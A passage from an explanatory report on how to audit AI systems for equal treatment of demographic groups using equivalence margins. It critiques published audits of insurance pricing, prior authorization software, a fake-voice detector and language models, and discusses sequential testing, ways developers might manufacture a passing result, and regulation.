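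The grader's accuracy needs to be checked separately for each group. If the auditor applied language A's accuracy to both languages, the corrected gap in the first row would be −0.5 points and the chatbot would still pass. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrated the same problem with two models instead of two groups. The graders were much better at judging one model's answers to biology questions than the other's, and a shared correction gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

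Prediction-powered inference instead uses the human checks to estimate the grader's average error and adjusts the reported rate accordingly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that it is more precise than the correction above, especially when the grader is poor. Prediction-powered inference is a good choice if people check a random sample of each group's answers, but Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the proportion of harmful answers differs between the checked sample and the audit.

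Repeated ratings from the same model grader cannot replace human checks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Guessed group labels

In real traffic, the auditor often has to guess a user's group from their name, postcode or writing style. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make them look more alike.

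Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of harmless requests from one group and 6% from another, the groups are the same size, and the auditor guesses group membership correctly for 80% of the people in each. The people labeled as the first group are then 80% first group and 20% second, so their refusal rate is 9.2%. The rate for those labeled as the second group is 6.8%, so the measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 4.

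The effect is stronger for a small group. If the first group makes up 10% of users and the guesses are just as accurate, only 31% of the people labeled as members actually belong to it, because most of the mistakes come from the much larger group. The apparent gap is then 1.1 points, and with enough data the chatbot passes the test.

If wrong guesses are unrelated to refusals, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a factor equal to the share of correct labels in one labeled group plus the share in the other, minus 1. The auditor can estimate those shares from users who state their group, then divide the measured gap and its interval by the factor. In the small-group example the factor is 0.28, so the correction makes the interval at least three and a half times as wide.

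The correction fails when the auditor guesses group labels from something that also affects the chatbot's responses. For example, if the auditor guesses race from dialect and the chatbot refuses messages in that dialect, the labels partly reflect who writes in that dialect, and the apparent gap could be larger than the true gap between racial groups.

Sometimes the true gap can't be determined from the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an auditor with two datasets. One might link postcodes to the system's decisions and the other might link postcodes to race, but neither links race to decisions. Suppose Black and White users in a postcode send equally many requests and the chatbot refuses 3% overall. It might refuse 3% from each group, or 6% from Black users and none from White users, or the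 reverse. The gap could be anything from −6 to +6 percentage points, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou show how to calculate the smallest range of gaps consistent with both datasets. The system should pass only if that whole range, widened to allow for sampling error, lies inside the margin. Better predictors of group membership narrow the range, but it is usually simpler to ask a sample of users for their group, or to use test prompts that state it.

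### What to fix in the analysis plan

Before collecting data, the auditor should write down:

- **Unit of analysis:** whether it is the prompt, the matched pair or the training run, and which prompts count as versions of one another.
- **System settings:** the model version, the temperature and the number of answers per prompt.
- **Standard error:** the formula, including how it handles clusters and any regression adjustment.
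- **Grader:** the model and its exact instructions, including how it should treat incoherent answers and harmful answers that open with a warning.
- **Human checks:** how many harmful and harmless answers people will check in each group, how the auditor will select them, and which correction will follow.
- **Group labels:** where they come from, how often they are wrong in each group, and what the auditor will do if the data give only a range for the gap.
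- **Alternative analyses:** which other temperatures, graders or scoring rules the auditor will try, and whether the system has to pass under all of them.

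## Three audits that declared a margin

Few published audits of AI systems declare a margin for the gap between demographic groups and then test whether the gap lies inside it. Huang and Hooker did this for car-insurance prices in Illinois. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) did it for software that reviews requests for medical care, and *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) did it for a detector of AI-generated speech.

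| | Car insurance | Medical requests | Voice detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | price quoted, adjusted for risk | disagreement with human reviewers | recordings classified correctly |
| Groups | mostly non-white and mostly white zip codes | sex, age, race, socioeconomic status | gender, age, region |
| Margin | 5% of the average price, and a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 | 5 points | 2 points |
| Sample | 923 zip codes for each of 34 insurers | 7,166 cases | 10,240 recordings |
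| Stated interval | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Verdict | all 34 insurers failed | race inconclusive, the rest passed | all passed |

### Car insurance in Illinois

Huang and Hooker reanalyzed prices that the news organization ProPublica published in 2017. Every price was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, so only the insurer and the zip code varied. The average price was $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were non-white, 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, although insurers' average claims costs were only 12% higher there. Huang and Hooker estimated the gap that remained for each insurer after adjusting for claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago.

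An insurer had to meet two margins to pass. The price gap had to be below 5% of the average premium, a tolerance from a draft Colorado regulation on life insurance, and the ratio of prices had to be between 0.80 and 1.25, as in the four-fifths rule. Any gap that met the first margin also met the second, so the second could not change any verdict.

The table shows what would have happened under each margin alone, for the insurers with the smallest and largest gaps and one in between.

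| Insurer | Extra charge in mostly non-white zip codes | 90% interval | Ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison | 9% | 7% to 11% | pass | fail |
| State Farm Mutual | 25% | 22% to 28% | inconclusive | fail |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 43% | 35% to 50% | fail | fail |

Garrison charged about $34 a year more in mostly non-white zip codes. That difference is well inside the ratio band but clearly outside the 5% margin, so whether Garrison passed depended on the margin chosen. With the ratio band alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would have passed, 8 would have been inconclusive and 9 would have failed.

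Huang and Hooker write that no interval comes near the upper limit of the ratio band, but nine of the intervals in their results lie entirely above it. The intervals they label as 90% extend only 1.28 standard errors either way, which makes them 80% intervals. The table above uses 90% intervals calculated from their standard errors, and the extra width doesn't change any of the 34 verdicts on either margin.

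A margin arguably couldn't be declared "in advance" for data that had been public for years, especially since ProPublica had already reported that minority neighborhoods paid more. Huang and Hooker took the 5% figure from a regulator, which helps, but they still chose which regulator's figure to use.

The adjustment for risk is a more serious weakness. The claims-cost figures are averages across all insurers for 2012 to 2014, and the insurance industry disputed ProPublica's use of them. If a legitimate risk factor missing from the analysis explained nearly half of Garrison's gap, the estimate would fall below 5%. Metropolitan's gap would be much harder to explain this way. The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they reflect only which zip codes were in the data.

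The intervals may also be too narrow. Insurers often set one rate for a whole territory, so neighboring zip codes are not independent. Garrison's result would change from a fail to inconclusive if its standard error were a little more than twice as large, which is possible. For most of the others, the standard error would have to be far larger.

The audit therefore gives good evidence that most of these insurers quoted this driver at least 5% more in mostly non-white areas than average claims costs would explain. It does not show what real customers paid or that any insurer used race.

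Huang and Hooker also tested whether claims costs were acting as a stand-in for race in each insurer's prices, and flagged 16 insurers. The test flags an insurer only if adding race to the analysis changes the estimated effect of claims costs significantly and by more than 10%. Because it is not an equivalence test, it does not show that claims costs weren't a stand-in for race at the 18 unflagged insurers.

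### Requests for medical care

US health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before they pay for a treatment, a process called prior authorization. Anterior sells software that uses language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's guidelines. The software either recommends approval or sends the request to a person for further review, and never recommends a denial. The audit used cases from the deployed system.

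Selvaraj and colleagues compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical need can differ between groups. They counted an error whenever the system disagreed with a nurse who had reviewed the same documents. Across 7,166 cases and 27 guidelines, the system wrongly approved 230 requests and needlessly escalated 203, an overall error rate of 6.0%.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Company's verdict |
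|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3,961 and 2,544 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | pass |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 2,241 and 4,545 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | pass |
| Non-white and white | 164 and 757 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | inconclusive |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 358 and 1,571 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | pass |

The company called the result for race inconclusive even though the interval lies inside the five-point margin. One of its reasons was that the comparison had only 51% power to detect a five-point gap, and the company wanted at least 80%. That is a weak reason, because low power doesn't make a pass in an equivalence test less trustworthy.

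The better reason is that the company based its final conclusions on results adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic at a time, and all three adjusted intervals for race crossed the margin. They ran from −4.7 to 5.5, −5.0 to 5.7 and −5.8 to 4.7 points. By a rough calculation, 90% intervals would just have fitted inside the margin, and every attribute would have passed, but the company kept to the stricter 95% level it had chosen.

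Selvaraj and colleagues justify the margin only by saying that five points is the smallest difference that matters in this kind of work. With an error rate of 6%, a five-point margin would allow one group's rate to reach 11%. The choice of margin hardly matters for sex and age, because the unadjusted results would have passed with a margin of 1.8 points. The results for socioeconomic status would have passed only with a margin of at least 2.9 points.

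#### What the error rate leaves out

Like a pooled refusal rate, the combined error rate could hide a difference that patients would notice, because it counts needless escalations, which can delay care, together with wrongful approvals, which don't. The system escalated 6.5% of the 3,104 requests that the nurses judged should be approved. Comparing that share between groups would show more directly who waits longer, but the company reported only the overall figure.

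The standard of correctness also came from the company's own reviewers. If they treated two groups differently and the system copied them, the audit would record no errors.

#### Missing race labels

The company merged all non-white patients into one group of 164, so even a clear pass would not have shown whether the system was equally safe for Black or Asian patients separately. It also had to leave 87% of cases out of the race comparison because the documents did not mention race. The remaining cases had an error rate of about 7.2%, compared with 6.0% overall. That difference could be due to chance, but cases that mention race may also differ from the rest.

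Missing race labels may be a bigger obstacle than too few patients. If the share of non-white patients was the same in the unlabeled cases as in the labeled ones, the company had about 1,100 more non-white patients in its data. With 757 white patients and the same 95% interval, an unadjusted comparison would need about 430 non-white patients to have an 80% chance of passing a fair system. Asking insurers for any race data they hold might settle the question without new cases.

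All three authors work for Anterior, which chose the margin, the groups and the exclusions. That is a reason to want an outside audit, though the company could have reported the unadjusted race result as a pass and did not. A sceptic can reasonably accept that the system disagreed with Anterior's reviewers about equally often for women and men, and for the two age groups. The socioeconomic result deserves less weight, because the company inferred status from the type of insurance and left out 73% of cases.

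### A detector of fake voices

Resemble AI sells a detector called DETECT-3B-Omni that classifies recordings as human or AI-generated. One intended use is monitoring phone calls for fraud. To test the detector, Müller and colleagues had eight people read each of 640 sentences aloud, then used voice-cloning systems to make a fake version of each recording. It classified 98.3% of the resulting 10,240 recordings correctly.

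The audit declared groups equivalent if the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy lay within two points of zero. Of its seven comparisons, three concerned the speaker and four concerned what the speaker said, such as ordinary business talk or an attempted scam. All four comparisons of what was said passed.

| Groups compared | Accuracy | Error rates | 99% interval for the gap in accuracy, in points | Verdict |
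|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 97.9% and 98.7% | 2.1% and 1.3% | −1.4 to −0.1 | pass |
| Under 40 and 40 or over | 98.5% and 98.0% | 1.5% and 2.0% | −0.2 to 1.1 | pass |
| East and west of the Mississippi | 98.7% and 97.7% | 1.3% and 2.3% | 0.3 to 1.7 | pass |

The one-point difference in accuracy, 98.7% versus 97.7%, means that the detector made mistakes about 77% more often on western speakers. The gap is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.0002 if the recordings are independent. It still passes because the whole interval for the gap is below two points. The gap between men and women is also significant and also passes.

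Two of these three intervals exclude a gap of zero, so the results don't support Müller and colleagues' conclusion that the detector "does not favor or penalize any demographic group".

They justify the two-point margin by noting that it is tighter than the margins in three large drug trials, which ranged from 3.5 to 12 points. But those trials' margins concern a different kind of harm. This detector makes so few mistakes that a two-point margin would allow one group's error rate to be more than double another's.

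#### False alarms on real voices

Overall accuracy also combines two very different errors. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of real recordings but missed fewer than 0.5% of the fakes. False alarms are the errors that would hurt genuine callers, so the false-alarm rate would have been a better primary measure for a claim about treating speakers fairly.

The audit doesn't report false alarms by region, but they can be estimated. If the detector missed fakes equally often in both regions, it wrongly flagged about 2.2% of real recordings from eastern speakers and 4.2% from western ones. The gap would be two points, right at the margin, with a 99% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.3, so the result would be inconclusive.

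#### Repeated speakers and sentences

The formula for the intervals treats all 10,240 recordings as independent, but each sentence appears 16 times and each speaker appears many more times than that. The repeated sentences should have little effect when comparing speakers, provided the groups read similar ones, but the repeated speakers could affect the intervals a great deal, for the same reason as repeated answers to one prompt.

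The description of the recordings doesn't give the number of speakers, but they came from 30 states, so there must have been at least 30. If there were 100, each would account for about 100 recordings, and a correlation of 0.01 between recordings of the same speaker would double the variance. With 30 speakers, a correlation of 0.003 would double it. The interval for region would then run from about zero to two points, so the gap might no longer be significant, and the detector might no longer pass.

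The auditors could check this by calculating an error rate for each speaker and comparing those rates between groups. Until they do, the regional pass is tentative. The results for what people said are more reliable, because there were 320 sentences of each kind and the gaps were close to zero.

Resemble AI also had an interest in the outcome. The audit presents its results as evidence that phone companies can use the detector under European privacy law, and its only author from outside Resemble AI works for the phone company Deutsche Telekom. All the speakers were native speakers of US English aged 20 to 55, and the audit did not compare races. A European phone company would mostly monitor people unlike these speakers. A sceptic can accept that the observed accuracy gaps between the speakers tested were at most about one percentage point, but not that the detector works equally well for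 everyone.

### Audits of general-purpose language models

No published audit appears to apply a declared margin to the refusal rates or harm rates of a general-purpose language model. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* measured refusals by group without declaring a margin, as did Khorramrouz and Levy. The closest work concerns other kinds of decisions or uses a different kind of test.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a system that detects harmful videos, counted a gap between groups as real only if it passed a five-point threshold and was statistically significant. The system wrongly flagged about 17% of harmless videos whose language it could not identify and 9% of those in English. The audit concluded that this eight-point gap "does not count as real" because it was not significant. But the first group had only 12 harmless videos, and the system flagged two of them.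 A 90% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 32 points, so an equivalence test with a five-point margin would have been inconclusive.

#### Hiring, lending and medical triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, whose names signaled their race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from gaps that an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid. The margins were 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale and 0.067 places when a model ranked four people.

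In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, and the 90% interval ended at 0.084, just inside the margin. The first set of hiring rankings was inconclusive. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more ranking positions, and the combined data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. Adding data after seeing a result can give a system an extra chance of a false pass. It probably didn't here, because the first interval was too wide to pass with any estimate. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the margin.

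A pass in this audit means the gap is smaller than one somebody else had found. This helps check whether that finding generalizes, but it doesn't mean the remaining gap is harmless. The results are averages over five models, so they don't show that any individual model would pass.

#### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models read descriptions of patients in pain that differed only in the patient's race and sex, or in a name suggesting them. They then rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. Young and Matthews compared each group's results with those for white men, using margins of one point for the pain rating and ten percentage points for how often a model offered an opioid.

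All 574 differences in pain ratings passed. Young and Matthews admit that a one-point margin is generous, and they also report results for tighter margins. All 238 differences from the 50 cases written by a clinician would have passed with a margin of about a quarter of a point. The conclusion about pain ratings is therefore convincing for these cases, even to someone who rejects the original margin.

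The results for opioids are weaker, and they are the closest thing here to a refusal rate, since a patient who isn't offered the drug goes without it. With the ten-point margin, 229 of the 238 differences passed. With a five-point margin, only 170 would have passed, and it would take a margin of 16.3 points for all of them to pass. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. As with a chatbot that almost never refuses, this left little room for other groups to get offers more often.

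Young and Matthews did not preregister their analysis and added the equivalence tests to the first part of the study after reviewing a draft. They used the same margins for the larger second part, so those margins were set before they had its results.

#### The same model on different hardware settings

A verdict can also depend on how a company runs its model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had the open model Mistral Small 3.2 predict from census records whether people were employed. They compared how often it predicted employment for men and for women, allowing a gap of up to five percentage points. At full numerical precision the gap was 5.7 points, so the model failed. In a cheaper low-precision configuration of the kind companies often use, the gap was 4.2 points, so the model passed.

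These verdicts were based on comparing the estimated gap with the tolerance, ignoring sampling error. Whenever changing the configuration reversed a verdict, the interval included the tolerance, so the three-way rule would generally have returned "inconclusive" for both configurations. Low precision was also not shown to make the model fairer. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that both versions gave the same number of people a positive decision, the low-precision version failed too. An auditor should therefore include numerical precision among the system settings fixed in the analysis plan.

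## Whether a declared margin can be audited in a deployed system

In two of the three published audits that declared a margin, a company tested its own product. Readers have to trust those companies about when they fixed the margin, how they chose the cases and whether they ran the test only once. An outsider could check these things if the developer had filed its plan in advance and kept a record of every response. It would then be fairly easy to check a gap between two large groups on test prompts, but checking it in real traffic depends on the developer's cooperation. For small groups, the result will often remain inconclusive.

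### What an outsider needs

To check a declared margin, an outside party needs:

- a dated plan with the margin, groups, primary rate, sample size and analysis, filed where the developer can't edit it
- the exact model version, plus the filters, settings and hidden instructions that real users get
- an account of how the auditor wrote or drew the cases, including any they left out
- one record per response, with the prompt, answer, group, time, model version and grade
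- the rule for each verdict and for when data collection stops.

The protocol that Huang and Hooker propose for insurance pricing covers most of this. The auditor sends all requests within a short period, so the company is less likely to update the system partway through. The auditor then stores the data with a hashed manifest. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the auditor publishes the hash straight away, anyone can later check whether the data has changed.

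A hash doesn't show that the developer disclosed every plan. A developer could hash ten plans with ten different margins and later reveal only the one with a margin its system met. A public register of all plans, including abandoned ones, would prevent this.

Keeping track of versions is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch. The card's dated change log records, for example, that OpenAI corrected its health results after finding a misconfigured evaluation. An equivalence claim needs a similar log that keeps the old figures alongside the new ones.

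The developer of a general-purpose model also can't do all of this alone. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, but that it is possible to specify the processes its providers and deployers should follow. If a hospital builds an assistant on someone else's model, the provider can document the model version, but the hospital is better placed to choose a margin for its patients and test the finished product.

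### Three ways to get the data

| Source | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor can't verify | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from outside | how the system answers identical requests | how it treats real users | almost none, because the users are invented |
| The provider's logs | refusal and harm rates in real traffic | users' groups, unless they stated them | high, because chats can include health, money and family matters |
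| A panel of consenting users | how it treats people whose group is known | whether the volunteers resemble other users | moderate, because members agree but people they mention don't |

Sending prompts from outside the company is the cheapest way to audit a deployed system, but the auditor may not be testing the intended model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this could happen in outside evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the company's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the programming interface, the evaluator got a refusal or could have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In Anthropic's coding tool, the only record of a switch to the older model was a separate log entry, so an auditor who missed it would mix the two models' results. An audit of the whole product should still count refusals by a safeguard, since the user gets no answer whether the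 safeguard or the model refuses.

An auditor can measure a rate across all real traffic only from the provider's logs, but companies often save conversations for other reasons, so the logs may not be a representative sample. If a safety team keeps every flagged conversation and one in 100 of the rest, the auditor can correct for this by counting each saved unflagged conversation 100 times, though this makes the estimate less precise. To limit the loss of privacy, the auditor could send analysis code to the provider and receive only totals. The auditor could then check that the logs are complete by sending some requests from ordinary accounts and asking the provider to find them.

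A panel solves the problem of unknown group membership, but it has to be fairly large. If each member sends 50 harmless requests a month and the correlation between one person's refusals is 0.05, those 50 requests carry as much information as about 14 independent ones. With a 6% refusal rate and a two-point margin, the auditor would need about 166 members from each group for a month, which is feasible for large groups but may be too many for a small one.

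For most chatbots, auditors could sensibly use outside prompts for the main test and a panel or logs to check whether those prompts resemble real use.

### How to manufacture a pass

A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always pass. Signs of this are a plan dated later than the first response, or an oddly specific margin just above the end of the confidence interval. Other ways to manipulate the test are harder to spot.

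#### Testing many models and releasing one

In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall use the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for searching through many models until one looks fair on a particular sample. This can happen by accident. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data to make positive decisions at similar rates for men and women, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points between the two rates, about twice that of any other type. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four.

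An equivalence test doesn't prevent d-hacking. If a developer has ten candidate models whose true gaps all equal the margin, and tests each on separate data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can reduce that risk to 5% by choosing a model first and testing it once on new data. Black and colleagues recommend registering fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis. Without such records, the first sign of d-hacking may be an outside retest that finds a much larger gap.

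#### Choosing favorable test conditions

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, show how much results can depend on the test. They had seven language models each write 1,000 question templates designed to provoke offensive answers, and used them to compare four chatbots' answers about women. Llama3-8B gave the weakest protection across all seven sets combined, but looked like the fairest of the four on the questions Mistral-7B had written.

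Conversation length also mattered. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came alone, but more discriminatory when the question came in the middle of a conversation about mathematics or health.

In another experiment, five models summarized 250 résumés, each with a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. A standard score for summary quality differed by no more than 0.02 between groups for any model. But when another model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected White candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. The size of that gap is uncertain with only 250 résumés, but the experiment shows how a developer could pass an equivalence test on a measure that has little to do with the harm.

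Zollo and colleagues suggest using several sources of hostile prompts together. An audit could also require the system to pass separately with each source, and in both short and long conversations. This wouldn't raise the risk of a false pass, though a fair system would need more data to pass every test.

#### Stopping when the interval fits

Suppose a chatbot's true gap is exactly at the two-point margin, and the developer collects 2,400 requests from each group every month. If the developer recalculates the interval each month from all the data so far and stops as soon as it falls within the margin, the chance of a false pass is about 13% after five months and 17% after ten. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, the chatbot will eventually pass. A final sample size that differs from the planned one is a warning sign, and timestamped records of each response let an outsider work out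 what the developer would have seen at each point.

#### Leaving out small groups

A developer can get rid of an inconclusive result by dropping the group from the analysis. An outsider can often spot this because the reported groups don't add up to the total. In Anterior's audit of software for medical requests, 380 of the 7,166 cases were in neither age group. Selvaraj and colleagues disclose that they excluded patients aged 21 or under because there were too few, so the passing result for age doesn't cover children.

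### Monitoring a system over time

Deployed systems change, so one audit isn't enough. But rerunning the test each month raises the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence, just as stopping data collection once the interval fits within the margin does. Sequential methods let the auditor check the results at any time without raising that risk.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) treats the audit as a series of bets. An imaginary skeptic starts with $1 and, before seeing each new pair of responses, bets that the system treats the groups differently. The payoffs are set so that the skeptic can't expect to gain if the system treats the groups the same. A large gain is therefore evidence of unequal treatment. If the system is fair, Ville's inequality guarantees that the skeptic has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often the auditor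 checks.

This method tests for unfairness, so a skeptic who stays poor doesn't show that the system is fair. To test for equivalence, the auditor has to reverse the bets. Suppose each round has one new harmless request from each group. Let *D* be 1 if the chatbot refuses only the smaller group's request, −1 if it refuses only the larger group's, and 0 otherwise. The first bettor bets that the gap is below +2 points, and each round multiplies their wealth by

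$$1 + \lambda\,(0.02 - D)$$

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, the bettor gains 0.4% when the chatbot treats both requests alike, loses 19.6% when it refuses only the smaller group's and gains 20.4% when it refuses only the larger group's. If the true gap is two points or more, *D* averages at least 0.02, so the bettor can't expect to gain. A second bettor uses 0.02 + *D* to bet that the gap is above −2 points.

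The chatbot passes once both bettors have each reached $20. If its gap is outside the margin, one of them is making a losing bet and will reach $20 at most 5% of the time. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, prove that a similar test is valid no matter when the auditor stops. Their test uses the smaller of the two bettors' amounts when the auditor stops, which makes it slightly stricter.

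Being able to stop at any time requires more data. If the chatbot refuses 6% of requests from both groups, these bets need roughly 3,600 requests per group for an 80% chance of a pass, compared with 2,400 for a single planned test. But for repeated testing, betting works better than rerunning an ordinary significance test. Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with such reruns on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated tests sometimes raised false alarms more than half the time. Halving the significance level for each new batch mostly fixed this, but those tests usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness.

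An auditor can also place such bets against every possible gap, not just the margin. The gaps that the bets haven't yet ruled out form an interval, and the series of intervals over time is a confidence sequence. At the 90% level, there is at least a 90% chance that every interval contains the true gap. The auditor declares a pass when the current interval lies entirely inside the margin, declares a fail when it lies entirely outside, and otherwise keeps collecting data. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests of this kind are formally equivalent to the methods behind adaptive designs, which allow researchers to change a trial while it is running. This equivalence may make the tests easier for regulators to accept.

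#### What happens when the model changes

A pass on the equivalence test doesn't carry over to an updated model, although evidence of unfairness can. If the skeptic in the original method gets rich over several versions, at least one version treated the groups differently. If both bettors in the equivalence test get rich over several versions, the gap was probably below +2 points for at least one version and above −2 points for at least one, possibly different, version. The current version could still be outside the margin.

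Suppose a chatbot refused 6% of 10,000 requests from each of two groups. After an update, it refuses 12% of 1,000 requests from the smaller group and 6% of 1,000 from the larger one. With data from both versions combined, the 90% interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from about 0 to 1.1 points, so the chatbot passes with a two-point margin. With data from the new version alone, the interval runs from 3.9 to 8.1 points, so it clearly fails.

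The bettors should therefore start again with $1 after each update. If the developer updates the system every month, a small group may never send enough requests for the auditor to reach a verdict on any version. The auditor can still use matched test prompts after each update, as long as the developer announces each one when it happens.

### What developers publish

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain some of what an equivalence test needs. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refuses requests designed to get around its safety training. It also describes a worse score on hateful image prompts as "not statistically significant". That comparison is between two models, but it has the same weakness as a nonsignificant difference between groups, because it sets no limit on how much worse the new model could be.

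The card also has tests for users under 18, in which Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. These tests don't compare users under 18 with adults, and the two age groups are supposed to get different treatment on some topics.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which tests whether answers depend on who the user is. Anthropic has published results on political even-handedness and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity. This doesn't show equal treatment of groups, because two models can perform comparably while both treat one group worse. Developers already run tests by group and calculate intervals. To support an equivalence claim, they would need to declare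 a margin first and then calculate intervals for the tests by group.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. Under rules the city issued in 2023, an independent auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. The employer must publish the results and repeat the audit every year. The rules don't set a passing ratio or require a confidence interval.

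The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the employer still has to publish the group's size and selection rate. Because the cutoff is a share, the auditor could leave out a group of 15,000 among a million applicants but would have to calculate a ratio for a group of six among 200. A cutoff based on the width of the interval would make more sense.

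Colorado adopted rules in 2023 on how life insurers must govern their use of algorithms and outside consumer data. The 5% tolerance that Huang and Hooker used comes from a separate 2023 draft on testing, and treating it as an equivalence margin was their idea. They say that Colorado and New York State now require firms to show that their pricing doesn't discriminate, but that the states' proposals specify test statistics without naming the kind of fairness those statistics measure.

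The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, to examine their data for bias, document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects, and keep dated, signed test reports. These records would help an outside auditor. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. This could allow tests on groups that developers couldn't otherwise identify, but an auditor may be unable to recheck the results once the labels are deleted. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

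The Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. Zollo and colleagues object that the Act and similar policies let developers choose the testing method, a choice that can reverse the result.

None of these texts requires a developer to prove that the gap between groups is within a margin. Black and colleagues make a good case for changing that. They argue that a company that claims its model is fair should face scrutiny comparable to that faced by people who allege discrimination. US courts have long expected those people to show that a disparity isn't due to chance or to a convenient choice of measurement.

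### Giving an inconclusive result consequences

If an inconclusive result has no consequences, a developer with an unfair system has an incentive to seek one, and a smaller audit makes one more likely. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of one group's harmless requests and 6% of another's, and the margin is two percentage points. With 1,000 requests from the first group and 10,000 from the second, the chatbot has about a 66% chance of failing the audit. With 100 and 1,000 requests, that chance falls to about 16%, and nearly all the other results are inconclusive.

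The regulator could start by setting a minimum sample size that gives a fair system an 80% chance of passing, which would rule out the 100-request audit. If the result were still inconclusive, the developer would have to collect a stated number of further cases by a deadline, and either use a sequential test or correct for testing twice. Until the system passed, the developer couldn't advertise equal treatment and would have to publish the confidence interval.

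The deadline should depend on how quickly cases can arrive. It could be days for test prompts but a year or more for real requests from a small group. The audit must also have a final stage, because if a system's gap is very close to the margin, the results could stay inconclusive forever. If they are still inconclusive at the final stage, the regulator could treat the claim of equal treatment as unsupported without treating the system as discriminatory.

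If inconclusive results kept products off the market, companies might stop serving small groups or press their members for sensitive data. Limiting what companies can claim about equal treatment carries less of this risk because people can still use the system. But such limits have little effect on a company that never planned to advertise equal treatment, so for high-stakes uses such as medical triage, the regulator would need a stronger measure, such as human review of refusals to the group in question.

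Koobs and Koning would avoid the inconclusive category. They argue that regulators should ask for the smallest margin the data support rather than a verdict against a fixed margin, because fixed margins are hard to justify. A regulator could then attach duties to that smallest margin. If it were under two points, the developer might only have to publish it. Between two and five points, the developer might have to retest every quarter, and above five it might have to add human review. A small audit would no longer help the developer, because a wide interval would bring heavier duties.

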